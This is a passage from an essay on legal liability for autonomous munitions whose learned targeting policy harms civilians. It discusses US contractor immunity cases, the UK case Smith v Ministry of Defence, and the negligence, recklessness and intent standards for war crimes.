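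The duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a developer who never searches for unlawful strategies has none to report. The justices considered a stricter rule but rejected it because it would have put contractors at risk unless they identified "all design defects". Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the defence would protect a contractor however obvious the defect was, "so long as the contractor missed it".

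Foreign victims of combat have an even harder case to win. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, alleging that defects in the system had contributed to the mistake. *Koohi v. United States* (Reinhardt, 1992) upheld the dismissal of both claims, holding that the government was immune and that neither it nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directed force in combat. The United States did pay the passengers' estates, without admitting fault.

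Reinhardt gave three reasons for keeping negligence law out of combat: forces may need to act boldly, war has too many innocent victims to single out a few for compensation, and few Americans would want to punish their own troops for protecting themselves. The first and third reasons are persuasive for a captain with minutes to decide, but much weaker for an engineer who had three years to put people in a simulation. The second would apply to the motorists as much as to the airline passengers.

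In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices narrowed contractors' protection from lawsuits. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued the contractor that employed the bomber, and the Army had found that the contractor supervised the bomber poorly. The majority let the claim proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. A contractor is protected when the claim in effect challenges a military decision, but not merely because it works in a war zone.

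This reasoning could help the motorists' relatives, since the military never decided to leave civilians out of the simulation. But the injured man was an American soldier, not someone near an American target, and the majority did not mention the airliner case, so the rule that contractors owe no duty to people who are attacked may survive. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence contractors are poised to reconsider how they approach risk and price contracts. The ruling would do some good if part of the higher price paid for better testing.

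British law is more open to claims about decisions made long before a battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims that better identification equipment and training would have prevented one British tank from firing on another in Iraq. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects it from negligence claims over active operations. A majority refused to extend this immunity to earlier decisions about equipment and training, when there is "time to think things through". The judges did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. They also warned against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

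Lord Mance dissented because he thought courts could not separate equipment failures from what happened on the battlefield. In the tank case, for example, an officer had allegedly learned where the other tanks were and failed to pass it on. Lord Mance also feared that judges would end up reviewing years of spending decisions. His first objection has less force for the lorry strike, because the learned policy chose the target and no gunner misidentified anything. His second objection applies fully to a claim that the ministry should have spent another $3 million on testing.

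The claimants in that case were British soldiers and their families, so the case does not establish a duty to foreign motorists. But the UK Supreme Court discussed an earlier ruling that British peacekeepers in Kosovo owed a duty of care to civilians they fired on. Lord Mance distinguished such operations from combat, and other judges might well do the same.

### Negligence, recklessness and war crimes

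Even a very careless developer or official has probably not committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that a person must mean to cause the harm or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An official who approves munitions with an 8 per cent chance of having an unlawful strategy is aware of a risk but does not know that harm will follow. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the intent must relate to a specific attack, so a commander whose autonomous weapon kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution.

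A military commander can be responsible for crimes that he or she should have known subordinates were committing, a standard that is closer to negligence. But this rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. A munition can't commit a crime because it can't form an intention, and if the crew who launched it did nothing criminal either, the commander isn't responsible under this rule.

Recklessness lies between negligence and intent. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In *Galić* (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this includes attacking them recklessly. The International Criminal Court has generally required more than recklessness, so the same conduct could be criminal before one court and not another.

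Whether an official was negligent or reckless depends mainly on what they knew. An official who never learns that the simulation has no civilians is at most negligent. One who reads a warning about this, knows that the munitions will fly over towns, and approves them without restriction comes much closer to recklessness, particularly if the missing trial would have taken only a week. Officials should not escape blame by deliberately leaving the test report unread, although it is hard to prove why somebody didn't read a report. Like the contractor's duty to warn, a rule based on knowledge gives people a reason not to ask. The best remedy is probably to require testers to list the simulation's omissions in the approval document itself, above the signature.

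A commander's knowledge can change quickly once the munitions are in service. The first strike on a crowded filling station may look like an accident. After the fifth, a commander who has seen the reports and launches more munitions over the same roads can hardly claim that the next strike was unforeseeable. The commander may by then expect such deaths in the ordinary course of events, which could satisfy even the stricter standard of the Rome Statute.
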